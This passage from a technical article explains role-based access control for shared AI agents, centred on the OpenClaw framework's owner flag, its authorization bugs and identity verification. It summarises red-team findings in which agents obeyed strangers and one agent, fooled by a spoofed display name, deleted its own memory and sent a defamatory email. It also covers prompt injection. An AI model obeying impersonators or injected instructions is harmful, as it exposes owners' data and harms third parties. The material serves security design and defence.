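# Graduated trust roles for AI agents: replacing the owner flag with roles tied to verified identity

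## Agents that take requests from many people

Graduated trust roles are a form of access control for AI agents that take requests from more than one person. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can plan a task and carry it out through other software, for instance by sending mail, editing a calendar or running commands. Many agents record only whether the person asking is their owner. Graduated roles replace this true-or-false value, the owner flag, with several named roles. Each role has its own permissions, and the software applies it only after checking who is asking.

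The caller is the person or agent whose message starts a piece of the agent's work. The owner is the person who sets the agent up, administers it and can change or revoke its permissions. When the owner is the only caller, access control mostly means keeping everyone else out, but it gets harder once the owner wants other people to use the agent for some things and not for others.

### What an agent is made of

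A language model only produces text, so developers surround it with ordinary software that turns some of that text into action. Suppose someone writes "find us an hour on Thursday" in a chat channel that includes the agent. An adapter for the chat service passes the message and the sender's account details to the gateway, the program that sits between the callers, the model and the tools. The gateway determines whether the sender may start the agent and which conversation the message belongs to. The software then combines the agent's standing instructions, notes from its memory files, the earlier conversation and the new message into one long text, called the prompt. The model responds with a request to use a tool, in this case a calendar lookup. Ordinary code runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a reply instead of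 another tool request.

The calendar service receives only the agent's login, which doesn't identify the person who wrote the message. The model receives that person's words, but as one piece of text among many. The gateway is therefore the natural place to check whether the caller is allowed to request an action before the agent takes it.

Much of the public evidence on shared agents comes from OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people install on their own computers or servers and reach through chat services such as Discord, Slack, Telegram and WhatsApp. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) dates its first release, under the name Clawdbot, to November 2025. It was renamed Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, then OpenClaw on January 29. According to OpenClaw's FAQ, an independent nonprofit foundation now runs the project,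 with OpenAI as one of several donors, and people typically use it to summarize mail and calendars, set reminders, do research and fill in web forms. The project has an unusually full public security record. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 470 advisories (public notices of security flaws) between January 31 and April 15, 2026, and OpenClaw's own list had reached 647 by late August. Those totals depend on how hard people looked for flaws and how openly the project published them, so they don't show whether OpenClaw is more or less secure than competitors that publish less.

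### How one agent comes to have many callers

OpenClaw began as software for one person. *From Laptop to Organization*, a United Nations University article on deploying it across an institution, describes that design as correct for a personal assistant but a security failure for an organisation. By default, the software put every conversation into one shared context, so when several people used the same deployment, one user's history, files and access keys became visible to the next.

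An agent with one owner can still end up receiving requests from other people. If it has its own email address, anyone can write to it. If it runs on its owner's chat account, it is present in every group the owner belongs to, as OpenClaw's *Groups* explains. By default, OpenClaw's gateway blocks group members until the owner puts them on an allowlist, and even then the agent replies only when someone mentions it. The allowlist controls who may start the agent, but not what each person may then have it do. Other agents can also send requests, since OpenClaw supports A2A, a common protocol that agents use to discover and message one another.

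OpenClaw's security guidance has changed with this use. An earlier version assumed a single user and warned that if everyone in a Slack workspace could message the agent, any of them could steer its tools. The current FAQ describes a gateway shared by a team as supported, with named roles to limit what each teammate can do. The trust boundary, the line around people and programs that are assumed not to attack each other, has not changed. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* allows one boundary per gateway and tells users who distrust each other to use separate gateways. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* states that within the boundary, anyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything the agent can do.

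The prompt can also contain text from people other than the caller. If a colleague asks for a summary of a discussion thread, the prompt may include messages from people who are not allowed to start the agent, and OpenClaw includes this surrounding text by default. An attacker can use such text for prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Because a role applies only to the caller, it does not by itself determine how to handle text from everyone else.

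### Ana's agent

A small invented case makes these distinctions easier to keep apart. Ana owns an agent that helps with her work. It has eight permissions.

| Permission | What it lets the agent do |
|---|---|
| Chat | Answer in text, without using any tool |
| See free/busy times | Look up when Ana is occupied, but not why or with whom |
| Create events | Put meetings in her calendar |
| Read a shared folder | Open the documents she keeps there for colleagues |
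| Read mail | Open any message in her mailbox |
| Run shell commands | Execute commands on the machine where the agent runs |
| Schedule jobs | Set up tasks that run later, with nobody present |
| Change configuration | Alter the agent's instructions, its tools and the list of who may use it |

Besides Ana, the agent has three callers. Ben is a colleague who often needs to meet her and works on documents in the shared folder. Chidi is a stranger who found the agent in a group chat. The third is Ben's scheduling agent, which writes to Ana's agent to find times that suit both Ben and Ana. An AI agent that sends requests in this way is called a peer agent.

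Some of the eight permissions include others. If shell commands run on the same machine as the gateway, under an account that can edit the gateway's files, anyone who can run commands can also change the configuration and give themselves every other permission in the table. OpenClaw's maintainers advise treating anyone who can modify the gateway's files as a trusted operator.

### The vocabulary of access control

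Computer scientists worked out most of the concepts for this problem when many users shared one large computer. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* distinguished authentication from authorization, two steps that are easy to confuse. Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request, a person "or other agent external to the protection system". Authorization grants that party access to something. When a message arrives under Ben's name, authentication checks whether Ben sent it, and authorization determines whether he may create an event in Ana's calendar.

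Authentication and authorization can fail independently. If Chidi changes his display name to "Ben" and the software accepts it as proof of identity, authentication has failed, and Chidi gets Ben's rights even if the list of those rights is correct. If the software correctly identifies Chidi but reads him Ana's mail anyway, authorization has failed.

A permission allows one kind of access, so reading a file and writing to it require separate permissions. A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to callers, which avoids having to decide every permission for each person. A scope is a named permission attached to a credential, such as a login token. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, for example, limit what a program connected to the gateway can do after it has authenticated. The software needs a rule for when role and scope conflict, for example if Ben's credential has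 a write scope but his role permits only reading.

Saltzer and Schroeder also set out eight design principles, which Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still presenting to computer security students four decades later. The best known is least privilege, which gives every program and user only the privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an error or accident. An agent that needs only free/busy times to answer Ben gets access to nothing else, so a misunderstanding in that conversation cannot expose Ana's mail. Another principle, fail-safe defaults, denies access unless specified conditions permit it. A mistake in such a system tends to cause a refusal, which somebody notices and reports, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets people in unnoticed. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that this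 depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and they were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed.

This scheme works less well when several people share an agent. Saltzer and Schroeder called the entity that receives authorizations a principal and treated it as the unit of accountability. They used a separate term, protection group, for a principal that several individuals use. Ana's agent is a protection group to her mail server, because requests that began with Ana, Ben and Chidi all arrive under one login and the server cannot distinguish them.

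### The confused deputy

What can happen next is known as the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* recounts a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users there could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a file of its own, so the staff had let it write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the billing file's name and told the compiler to send debugging output there. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

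The problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the staff who installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Its code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Hardy considers having the compiler reject file names in the protected directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Rejecting only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever the staff added a new one.

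Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. The user sends a capability for the output file with the request, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to send.

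Ana's agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds her authority over her mailbox and her machine, and it accepts requests from people who lack that authority. If Chidi asks it to summarise her latest messages, the mail server will accept the agent's login. The compiler followed fixed code, so a programmer could in principle trace each write to its source. The agent's case is worse because its next action comes from a language model that takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that this makes language models "inherently confusable" deputies, whose risk designers can reduce but not remove. He recommends limiting what the system can do with ordinary safeguards that don't rely on the model. He also repeats a rule from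 a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to the level of any party whose information it processes.

For direct requests, this rule does roughly what roles are meant to do. Chidi's question would run with Chidi's permissions, however persuasive its wording. Taken literally, though, the rule also applies to what the agent reads. If the agent opened an email from Chidi, even at Ana's request, it would have to lose the ability to run shell commands while it dealt with that email. Few owners would accept that without some way to restore the permission.

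### The *Agents of Chaos* study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public record of how shared agents behave under pressure. In February 2026, the team gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to red-team a group of live OpenClaw agents, meaning to try deliberately to break them.

Shapira and colleagues name six agents on two Discord servers. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights, while Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own isolated virtual machine, with storage that persisted between conversations, and communicated mostly through Discord and email. The agents could run any shell command, in some cases with full administrator rights, and could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. Despite this access, people initiated most of the actions,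 and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even after being told to act on their own.

The researchers first gave the agents a structured exercise: find and email members of the lab, given only their names. The researchers were then free to try what they liked, including impersonation, social pressure, exhausting the agents' resources and planting instructions in outside documents. They reported eleven case studies, including ones in which agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information or accepted a false owner. They also described several attacks that failed.

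Shapira and colleagues define the owner as the person who first configures the agent, controls the environment it runs in and can modify or revoke its permissions. A non-owner is anyone who interacts with the agent without administrative authority. They add that a displayed identity is not the same as verified authority. The two categories work well for describing attacks but would be crude as a policy, because they group Ben and Chidi together as non-owners and have no separate category for Ben's scheduling agent.

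Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up went against OpenClaw's security recommendations, which were not designed for several users sharing one agent and advised against giving untrusted people direct access to a channel such as Discord. It is fair to object that the study broke a product by using it in a way its makers had warned against. The objection carries less weight for the general question, because people do put agents into group chats and OpenClaw has since come to support shared use among people who trust each other. Shapira and colleagues describe the agents' free access to the shell as a departure from the default settings, but OpenClaw's current trust model also lets a single operator's agent run commands on the host without asking for approval.

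The method has a more basic limit. The researchers were looking for failures, and one example is enough to prove that a failure is possible. They did not try to estimate failure rates or run the same attacks on a matched set of agents with narrower permissions. The study therefore shows that an agent will sometimes hand over private mail to someone with no right to it, but Ana cannot learn from it whether to expect that once in ten requests or once in ten thousand, or how much a better set of roles would lower the rate.

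## How an owner flag works and where it fails

### One message through the early design

OpenClaw's owner flag is a variable named senderIsOwner. Suppose Ben sends Ana's agent a direct message on Discord in early March 2026. The gateway first checks whether Ben may talk to the agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), an unknown sender receives a pairing code by default, and the agent ignores his messages until the owner approves him. Once Ana approves Ben, and before calling the language model, the gateway checks whether he is an owner.

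OpenClaw's *fix(auth): treat unconfigured-owner sessions as owner for ownerOnly tools (#26331)*, a code change that followed version 2026.2.26, sets senderIsOwner to true if any of these conditions holds:

- The sender's account number is on the owner list, a setting named ownerAllowFrom.
- The owner list contains a wildcard, an asterisk that matches everyone.
- The message comes through OpenClaw's own web chat, over a connection that has the administrator scope.
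- Nobody has filled in the owner list, the message is a direct one, and it carries an account number for the sender.

Otherwise the value is false. The last condition helps people who install OpenClaw for themselves. They may never write an owner list, and without one, before this change, the software refused them owner-only tools when they wrote from Discord. But on a shared agent, if Ana approves Ben for direct messages and has not listed herself as owner, Ben counts as an owner whenever he writes privately, and Ana counts as a non-owner whenever she writes in a Discord group.

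The gateway then uses the value to choose which tools to offer the model. In February 2026, OpenClaw's *fix: harden agent gateway authorization scopes* added the gateway and cron tools to an owner-only list that had held only the WhatsApp login. The gateway tool, which shares its name with the program it controls, could rewrite the configuration and update the software. The cron tool creates scheduled jobs. These tools correspond to the last two permissions in Ana's table. By September 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, the gateway tool could only read the configuration and start updates. It stayed owner-only because a configuration file can expose secrets.

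If senderIsOwner is false, the software removes these tools from the list before it calls the model, so Ben can't get access to them by phrasing his request cleverly. In the February version, each of the two tools also checked the flag itself and returned an error if it was false.

The flag restricts little else. *Security* warns that any allowed sender can still get the agent to run shell commands, drive a browser and use its file and network tools. OpenClaw's *Security Policy*, from early 2026, adds that commands run directly on the gateway's machine unless the owner turns on a sandbox, a closed environment for running them. Without a sandbox, the flag keeps Ben from using the configuration tool but leaves him a shell that may be able to open the same configuration file. Ana could remove the agent's shell access, but she would lose it too. OpenClaw also added a setting that gives individual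 senders in a group chat their own tool policy.

### Four callers, two sets of permissions

Ana's four callers need four different things, so she would still have a problem even if OpenClaw's code were perfect and she could choose exactly what non-owners may do.

| Permission | Ana | Ben | Chidi | Ben's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | yes | yes | yes | no |
| See free/busy times | yes | yes | no | yes |
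| Create events | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Read a shared folder | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read mail | yes | no | no | no |
| Run shell commands | yes | no | no | no |
| Schedule jobs | yes | no | no | no |
| Change configuration | yes | no | no | no |

An owner flag sorts callers into two groups, so it supports only two sets of permissions. Ana, the owner, correctly gets all eight permissions. Ben, Chidi and Ben's agent share the other set, so each permission is on or off for all three. The three have the same needs in the bottom four rows but different needs in the top four. However Ana sets each of those top four, at least one caller has a permission it doesn't need or lacks one it does, so there are always at least four errors.

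| What Ana does | Unneeded permissions granted | Needed permissions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Allows non-owners chat, free/busy times and events | 3 | 1 |
| Allows only what all three non-owners need | 0 | 7 |
| Allows whatever any non-owner needs | 5 | 0 |
| Withholds only scheduling and configuration | 11 | 0 |
| Makes Ben an owner and allows the other two nothing | 4 | 3 |

Allowing chat, free/busy times and events reaches the minimum. Ben's agent can then chat, and Chidi can see Ana's free/busy times and put events in her calendar, though neither needs to. Ben can't open the shared folder. If Ana never wants to give anyone too much, she has to refuse everything, because there is no permission that all three need. In early 2026, OpenClaw's flag by itself withheld only scheduling and configuration on an agent with all eight abilities and no other restrictions. With that setting, the three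 callers hold six permissions each, eighteen in all, but need only seven.

These counts weight every error equally, but some errors do more harm than others. A scheduling agent that can also chat does no harm, while a stranger who can fill Ana's calendar is at least a nuisance. The most serious errors come from making someone an owner to fix a missing permission. Ben can't open the shared folder, and the only way to give him more access than Chidi is to make him an owner. That also gives him access to Ana's mail, her shell, her scheduled jobs and the configuration, which includes the list of owners. The total number of errors rises too, because Chidi and Ben's agent still share one set of permissions even though they need entirely different ones. This causes at least three errors in addition to Ben's four.

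Other frameworks make the same two-way split. According to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*, Hermes Agent lets administrators use every command and regular users use only the commands an administrator names. Until someone writes the list of administrators, every allowed user can run every command.

### Where the code went wrong

A two-way split also fails when the code computes or checks the value incorrectly. OpenClaw's developers repeatedly made one of these mistakes in the first months of 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the dominant pattern in OpenClaw's advisories was trust enforced separately at each place in the code instead of through one policy, and the owner flag's history fits that pattern well.

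The clearest case involved Discord voice channels, where the agent's software transcribed what people said and passed the text to a function named agentCommand. The voice code left out senderIsOwner, and agentCommand treated a missing value as true. As a result, a non-owner speaking in the channel could access the gateway and cron tools, according to *CVE-2026-32035* (2026), an entry in GitLab's advisory database.

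The tool filter from the February change treated an unknown owner status as false, but here agentCommand had already replaced the unknown value with true before the filter ran. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default has to hold at every step that can fill in a missing value. Version 2026.3.2 made the voice code pass an explicit value. The security company Miggo's copy of the full advisory, *GHSA-wpg9-4g4v-f9rc*, also prescribes false whenever the owner status of a chat message is unknown. The maintainers lowered the severity from high to medium, partly because the attacker had to be in the same voice channel as the trusted operator.

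A bug in wildcard handling let people who were only allowed to message an agent use its owner's slash commands, which are messages such as /config that the gateway carries out itself without calling the model. A channel's allowlist can contain an asterisk, meaning that anyone may write to the agent. On channels that required an owner for certain commands but had no owner list, the code also used this asterisk to decide who the owner was, so anyone could use commands such as /send, /config and /debug. The bug did not by itself give access to the owner-only tools or the machine. OSV's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, rates it 2.3 out of 10. According to Miggo, version 2026.4.21 fixes the bug by requiring a specific owner identity or the internal administrator scope.

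OSV's *CVE-2026-53854* (2026) describes a related fault in versions before 2026.4.25, where a wildcard in the owner list carried over from one channel to another. According to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*, a channel that enforces ownership now refuses owner-only commands if the owner list is empty, and a wildcard in the channel's allowlist is no longer enough to permit them.

OpenClaw's documentation reserved the /send command, which turns the agent's replies in a conversation on or off, for owners. But the code checked only isAuthorizedSender, which is true for anyone allowed to run commands, and not the separate senderIsOwner value. Ben could have silenced the agent in a shared chat, or switched its replies back on after Ana had switched them off. OSV's *GHSA-39mp-545q-w789* (2026) notes that an existing test already confirmed that a sender could be authorized without being an owner, so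 the developers knew about the difference. Version 2026.3.24 fixed /send. An earlier advisory had covered the same mistake in /config and /debug, and Miggo's *GHSA-p73f-w79w-jqr5* describes another way commands could skip the owner check.

The owner-only tools had a similar weakness in February. The software recognised them by name and did not apply the check consistently across code paths. A tool that called the gateway also received administrator, approval and pairing scopes by default, even if it only needed to read a status. The February repair, recorded in OSV's *GHSA-2hm8-rqrm-xfjq* (2026), was more thorough than most. The developers marked each owner-only tool in its own description and moved enforcement into one shared wrapper. They also wrote a table that assigns every gateway operation the narrowest scope it needs. An operation missing from the table gets no scope, and a test catches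 the omission.

The most serious of these faults, rated 8.7, arose from the interaction between the owner flag and OpenClaw's scopes. A program whose credential allowed writing but not administration could connect to the gateway and start an agent run with access to the gateway and cron tools. This let callers perform administrative actions beyond their write scope, according to OSV's *GHSA-jr6x-2q95-fh2g* (2026). As with Hardy's compiler, the agent used its own authority for a caller who had less. Since version 2026.3.1, OpenClaw has also enforced the owner check during agent runs.

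### What more roles would repair

Only the errors in Ana's table come from having a single bit. However carefully it is programmed, a system with one bit can't give Ben the shared folder without also giving it to Chidi. The coding faults could all occur in a system with ten roles. For example, its developers could let a missing role default to the most powerful one, or check for "may run commands" where they meant "may administer".

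OpenClaw's scopes were already more finely divided than its owner flag, yet GitLab lists an advisory in which the command for editing allowlists did not require the administrator scope, so callers with only the write scope could use it. Adding roles can create new places for this kind of error, because two schemes that both describe the caller have to agree. The write-scope fault appeared where the scopes and the owner flag disagreed.

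More roles might still reduce the damage. With an owner flag, any error in the caller's favour makes him an owner, as happened in the voice channel. With graduated roles, if Ana's software mistook Ben's agent for Ben, it would grant the agent only two extra permissions, chat and the shared folder, and neither includes shell access. This helps only when the error assigns a role close to the correct one, and a bad default can just as easily assign the top role.

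Central enforcement looks at least as important as the number of roles. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) identifies 521 instances of known types of software weakness in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Access-control failures were among the most common, along with exposed data, injection and unsafe execution. These are counts of reported weaknesses, not successful attacks, and Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that each weakness was exploitable.

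In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) regard missing checks of this kind as ordinary software faults in a program with unusual authority, since it has access to the user's shell, files and stored credentials. They wrote search rules based on 229 OpenClaw advisories and tested them on 217 later ones. With the new rules, two standard code scanners found 66.8 and 75.1 percent of the later flaws, up from 21.7 and 13.8 percent. The advisories covered much more than owner checks, and the rules raised many false alarms on live code. Even so, the result suggests that developers keep making the same recognisable mistakes, which tests and scanners can look for under any permission scheme.

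### Separate gateways instead of roles

OpenClaw's maintainers never offered the owner flag as a barrier between people who distrust each other. In early 2026, their *Security Policy* recommended one user per machine and one gateway for that user. It allowed a company to share an agent if everyone using it was inside the same trust boundary and the agent was used only for business, preferably on its own machine and with its own accounts. OpenClaw describes even the later named roles as "collaboration guardrails, not tenant isolation".

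A good argument for this position is that all callers steer one program with one set of logins, so finer labels on them could suggest a separation that the program doesn't enforce. On this view, the flag mainly stops a trusted colleague from doing lasting damage by accident, so it makes sense to guard configuration and scheduling first. The maintainers still treated bypasses of the flag as real vulnerabilities. They rejected reports that assumed hostile users on one gateway, but accepted those in which a documented owner-only control failed.

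OpenClaw's maintainers advise separate gateways for people outside the trust boundary. *Multi-tenant hosting* describes an experimental tool, Fleet, that runs one copy of OpenClaw, called a cell, for each tenant (a person or organisation with its own trust boundary). Each cell has its own gateway, stored data, credentials and chat accounts. It runs in a container, a closed-off environment, and on its own network, so cells cannot contact each other directly. The maintainers suggest a stronger kind of container or a virtual machine for riskier work, and separate machines for hostile tenants.

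Isolation, unlike a role, protects Ana's mail without depending on someone having written the right check in the right place. If Chidi has his own cell and persuades its agent to read every mailbox it can reach, the agent still can't read Ana's because it has no login for it. In a cell with a single user, the faults described above would have given that user only powers he already had.

All of Fleet's tenants have to trust whoever runs the host, since an administrator there can read their data and their access tokens. Outgoing network traffic is unrestricted by default. Fleet has no shared chat account and no way to route incoming messages to the right cell, so each tenant needs its own account on every chat service and its own full copy of the software, which someone has to keep updated.

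Ana's greater difficulty is that Ben wants to reach her calendar. A cell is useful to him only if it can access that calendar, so it has to hold one of her credentials. If her calendar and file services offer it, she could give the cell a login restricted to free/busy times, new events and the shared folder. The separate agent and restricted login would together amount to a role for Ben.

Ana can do something similar with less overhead by running several agents on one gateway. *Tool and agent permissions* gives the example of a personal agent with full access, a family agent that can only read, and a public agent without files or a shell. These agents share a trust boundary, and by default an agent outside a sandbox can read the others' conversations and send them messages. An owner who wants to keep the agents separate also has to restrict this access and messaging.

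Anthropic's Claude Tag, an assistant for Slack released in June 2026, sets permissions by channel. According to Tenable, a security company, every member of a channel gets the same access, while a direct message uses the sender's own account. That suits a project team with common files. But if Ben and Chidi were in the same channel, they would again share one set of permissions.

An owner flag with isolation is therefore the better choice when every caller is either someone the owner would trust with everything the agent can do or someone who needs none of her resources. Examples are a personal assistant with one user and a company hosting agents for unrelated customers. Roles become worthwhile when several people need different parts of the same person's resources.

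Chidi needs only chat, so Ana can give him a separate public agent with no tools and no access to her data. Ben and his scheduling agent are then the only non-owners on her main agent, and the minimum number of errors falls from four to two. If she allows them everything Ben needs, both have all the permissions they need, but Ben's agent can also chat and read the shared folder, which it doesn't need to do. Removing those last two errors would take another separate agent or a third set of permissions.

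## Establishing who is asking

A third set of permissions helps Ana only if her gateway can distinguish Ben from his scheduling agent, and both from Chidi. Each message carries some evidence of who sent it. An impostor can fake some kinds in seconds but would have to break into an account or a device to fake others.

| Evidence that a message is from Ben | What an impostor has to do |
|---|---|
| A name in the text, such as "this is Ben" | Type it |
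| A display name | Change a profile setting |
| The chat platform's permanent account number | Get into Ben's account, or forge a message from the platform |
| A signed token | Steal a token that is still valid, or get into the account Ben logs in with |
| A token bound to a key | Gain use of the private key on Ben's device, or get into the account he logs in with |

This order is a rule of thumb. If a login service accepts weak passwords, its tokens may be weaker evidence of identity than the account number of a Discord user who logs in with a security key.

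### A false name in a new channel

In their eighth case study, Shapira and colleagues tested how an agent named Ash responds to a false display name. A researcher who was not Ash's owner repeatedly asked it for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused them and said they should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Discord account numbers stay the same when a display name changes, so Ash noticed that the number did not match Chris's and refused again.

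Next, the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. In that channel, Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person, and it inferred ownership mainly from the display name and the tone of the messages. It complied with a request to shut down and deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings, character description and records of people. The researcher could also change the agent's name and reassign administrative access by adding new instructions to its context. In a later test, another person posing as "Chris" got Ash to send a made-up, defamatory emergency warning to its whole mailing list.

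Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded by using the owner's display name in a new channel. A display name was not always enough, but it was enough in a conversation without any history. An account number helps only if there is a trusted number to compare it with, and the new channel lacked the history that had supplied one in the first channel.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's standing instructions, so that it is present in every channel. They call this a partial remedy, since an agent that works across many services may not find a stable number on each. The language model would also still have to make the comparison, and Ash could edit its own instruction files. Ordinary code in the gateway can compare the two numbers, and a persuasive message can't change the result. This check would have stopped the attack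 only if it also controlled access to the shell and the files, which OpenClaw's owner flag did not restrict in early 2026.

### Allowlists that matched names

Developers can make the same mistake in ordinary code by comparing the wrong field. Suwansathit and colleagues place 119 of the 470 OpenClaw advisories they studied, about a quarter, in the part of the software that receives messages from chat services. Only the gateway's connection interface had more, at 121. They trace the 119 advisories to one recurring root cause: the software based security decisions on identity fields that users can change.

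Their closer breakdown covers fewer advisories: 13 in which a changeable name let someone past an allowlist, 10 in which the software failed to verify that a message came from the chat platform, and 12 in which it leaked credentials or let injected content through to the agent. These add up to 35, the number of channel advisories in the team's February 2026 snapshot of 190, so the 13 bypasses are best read as out of 35 rather than 119. There is no matching count for the full set.

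One of the 13 concerned Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that gives each user a permanent identifier and a display name. If an owner put "alice" on the allowlist, OpenClaw accepted any sender whose identifier or display name was "alice". Anyone on the service could choose that display name. The developers fixed this by deleting the code that checked display names.

Telegram usernames caused a slower version of the problem. A Telegram account has a permanent number and may also have a username, which someone else can claim if the holder gives it up. An owner who allowed "@alice" could therefore admit a stranger months later without changing anything. OpenClaw's developers had written a test confirming that usernames worked in the allowlist. The fix reversed the test's expected result, so it now confirms that the software blocks usernames.

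Simply dropping usernames would have locked out people owners meant to admit, so the developers added a repair command that looks up each listed username on Telegram and replaces it with the account's number. The command can only find the account that holds the username when it runs. If "@alice" now belongs to someone else, the command would presumably give that person a permanent entry, so an owner should check the results with the people concerned.

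Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the error recurred because developers wrote a separate adapter for each of 15 platforms, and that one shared function for choosing the identity field would have prevented all 13 bypasses. Later advisories fit this diagnosis. Discord was already among the affected platforms, yet OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), published in June, describes display names matching Discord allowlists in versions before 2026.5.7. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes a similar error on Slack, which version 2026.5.3 fixed. OpenClaw now advises owners to prefer numeric or user IDs to display names wherever a channel supports both.

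Even a permanent number is good evidence only if it came from the chat platform. Many platforms deliver messages by calling a web address on the gateway, and anyone who discovers that address can call it too, with any account number they like. To prevent this, the platform and the gateway usually share a secret. The platform uses it to compute a short code from each message, and the gateway repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. A forger without the secret can't produce a matching code. In the 10 verification failures, OpenClaw accepted messages without a proper check of this kind. Some adapters skipped the check for traffic that came through a local proxy, a program that forwards requests from elsewhere. For Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, the documentation called the exception "less secure", but in practice it could turn the check off.

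### Identity from a source the caller controls

The gateway can have the correct identity and still not use it. Three further OpenClaw flaws arose because the software took the caller's identity or owner status from a value the caller could influence.

In OpenClaw's tool rules for individual members of a group chat, the owner could write a key such as "ben" without specifying whether it was an account ID, a username or a display name. Another sender could then choose a matching name and receive the tools meant for Ben, according to OSV's *GHSA-wpph-cjgr-7c39* (2026). Since version 2026.2.22, owners can give each key a type, such as "id:" or "name:", and the software matches older keys without a type only against account IDs. Owners can still match on a display name, but they must use the "name:" type to do so.

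CVE-2026-27484 concerned Discord moderation, where an agent with the right permissions can silence, remove or ban members of a server. According to GCVE's *GHSA-WH94-P5M6-MR7J* (2026), when a moderation request came through a tool call, the software read the sender's identity from the call's parameters. The model writes those parameters after reading the sender's message, so Chidi could try to get it to enter an administrator's user ID instead of his own. Version 2026.2.18 takes the identity from a value the gateway records when the message arrives, and also checks that the sender has the Discord permission for the action.

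CVE-2026-44118 let programs on the gateway's own machine claim to be acting for the owner. The programs connected through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to link agents with tools. OpenClaw read their owner status from a header, a labelled line sent with a request, which a program could write itself. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) rates the flaw 8.5 out of 10. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, version 2026.4.22 issues separate tokens for owners and non-owners and sets senderIsOwner based only on the token used. A program can no longer gain owner status by editing the header, although it would still count as the owner if it obtained the owner's token.

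### Checking a signed token

Slack or a calendar service can't identify someone from a Discord account number, but a signed token can carry an identity from one service to another. A login service, called the issuer, checks who the user is, then writes and signs a few claims about them. A common format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which contains the claims, the signature and a header that names the signing method. Services can use the signature to detect changes, but it doesn't encrypt the claims, so anyone who obtains an ordinary signed token can read them.

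Suppose Ben's employer runs a login service, and Ana has registered her gateway there under the name "ana-agent". At 10:07, her gateway receives a token with these claims:

| Claim | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The employer's login service |
| Audience | ana-agent |
| Subject | 7c41 |
| Name | Ben |
| Issued at | 10:00 |
| Expires at | 10:10 |

The gateway makes five checks and rejects the token if any of them fails.

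1. It checks the signature with the login service's public key, which can confirm a signature but can't create one. The gateway must get this key from a place Ana configured, not from an address in the token. If Chidi changes 7c41 to Ana's number, the signature no longer fits the claims. Ana's software also has to fix the acceptable signing methods in advance, because some early JWT libraries accepted a token whose header simply declared that it had no signature.
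2. It compares the issuer with the login service whose key it used. A gateway that trusts two services could otherwise confuse user 7c41 at Ben's employer with a different user 7c41 somewhere else.
3. It checks that the audience is "ana-agent". Ben may use the same login for a site that orders lunch, and that site then receives a genuine, correctly signed token about him. Without this check, the site's operator could present the token to Ana's gateway and pass as Ben.
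4. It compares the expiry time with the clock. At 10:07 the token is valid, and at 10:12 it would not be, even if the gateway allowed a minute for clocks that disagree.
5. It looks up the issuer and the subject together in its own records and finds Ben. Only now does it have an identity to which it can assign a role.

The gateway doesn't use the name. OpenID Connect, the login standard that many such services follow, treats only the issuer and subject together as a stable identifier for a person. An email address can change, and a company can give a former employee's address to a newcomer. Software that looks people up by email can therefore repeat the Telegram mistake even when the token's signature is valid. The signature shows that the issuer put the address in the token, but not that the address still belongs to the same person.

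### ID tokens and access tokens

OpenID Connect builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one program to use another service on her behalf. The program calls the service with an OAuth access token, whose audience is the service. OpenID Connect adds an ID token, which identifies the user to the program she has logged in to and has that program as its audience.

When Ben logs in on the web page of Ana's agent, her gateway should receive an ID token. If he later calls the gateway from another program, that program should present an access token issued for the gateway. Ana's agent needs its own access token to read her calendar. Shapira and colleagues mention an owner using OAuth to give an agent read-only access to a Google calendar.

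Developers sometimes treat an access token as proof of login. For example, a gateway might log Ben in whenever it receives a token that can fetch his profile. But every program that Ben has allowed to read his profile holds such a token, and any of them could send it to the gateway. An access token also doesn't have to identify a person. It may be a random string that only the issuer can interpret, in which case the receiving service has to check with the issuer that it is valid.

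### Tokens that work for a thief

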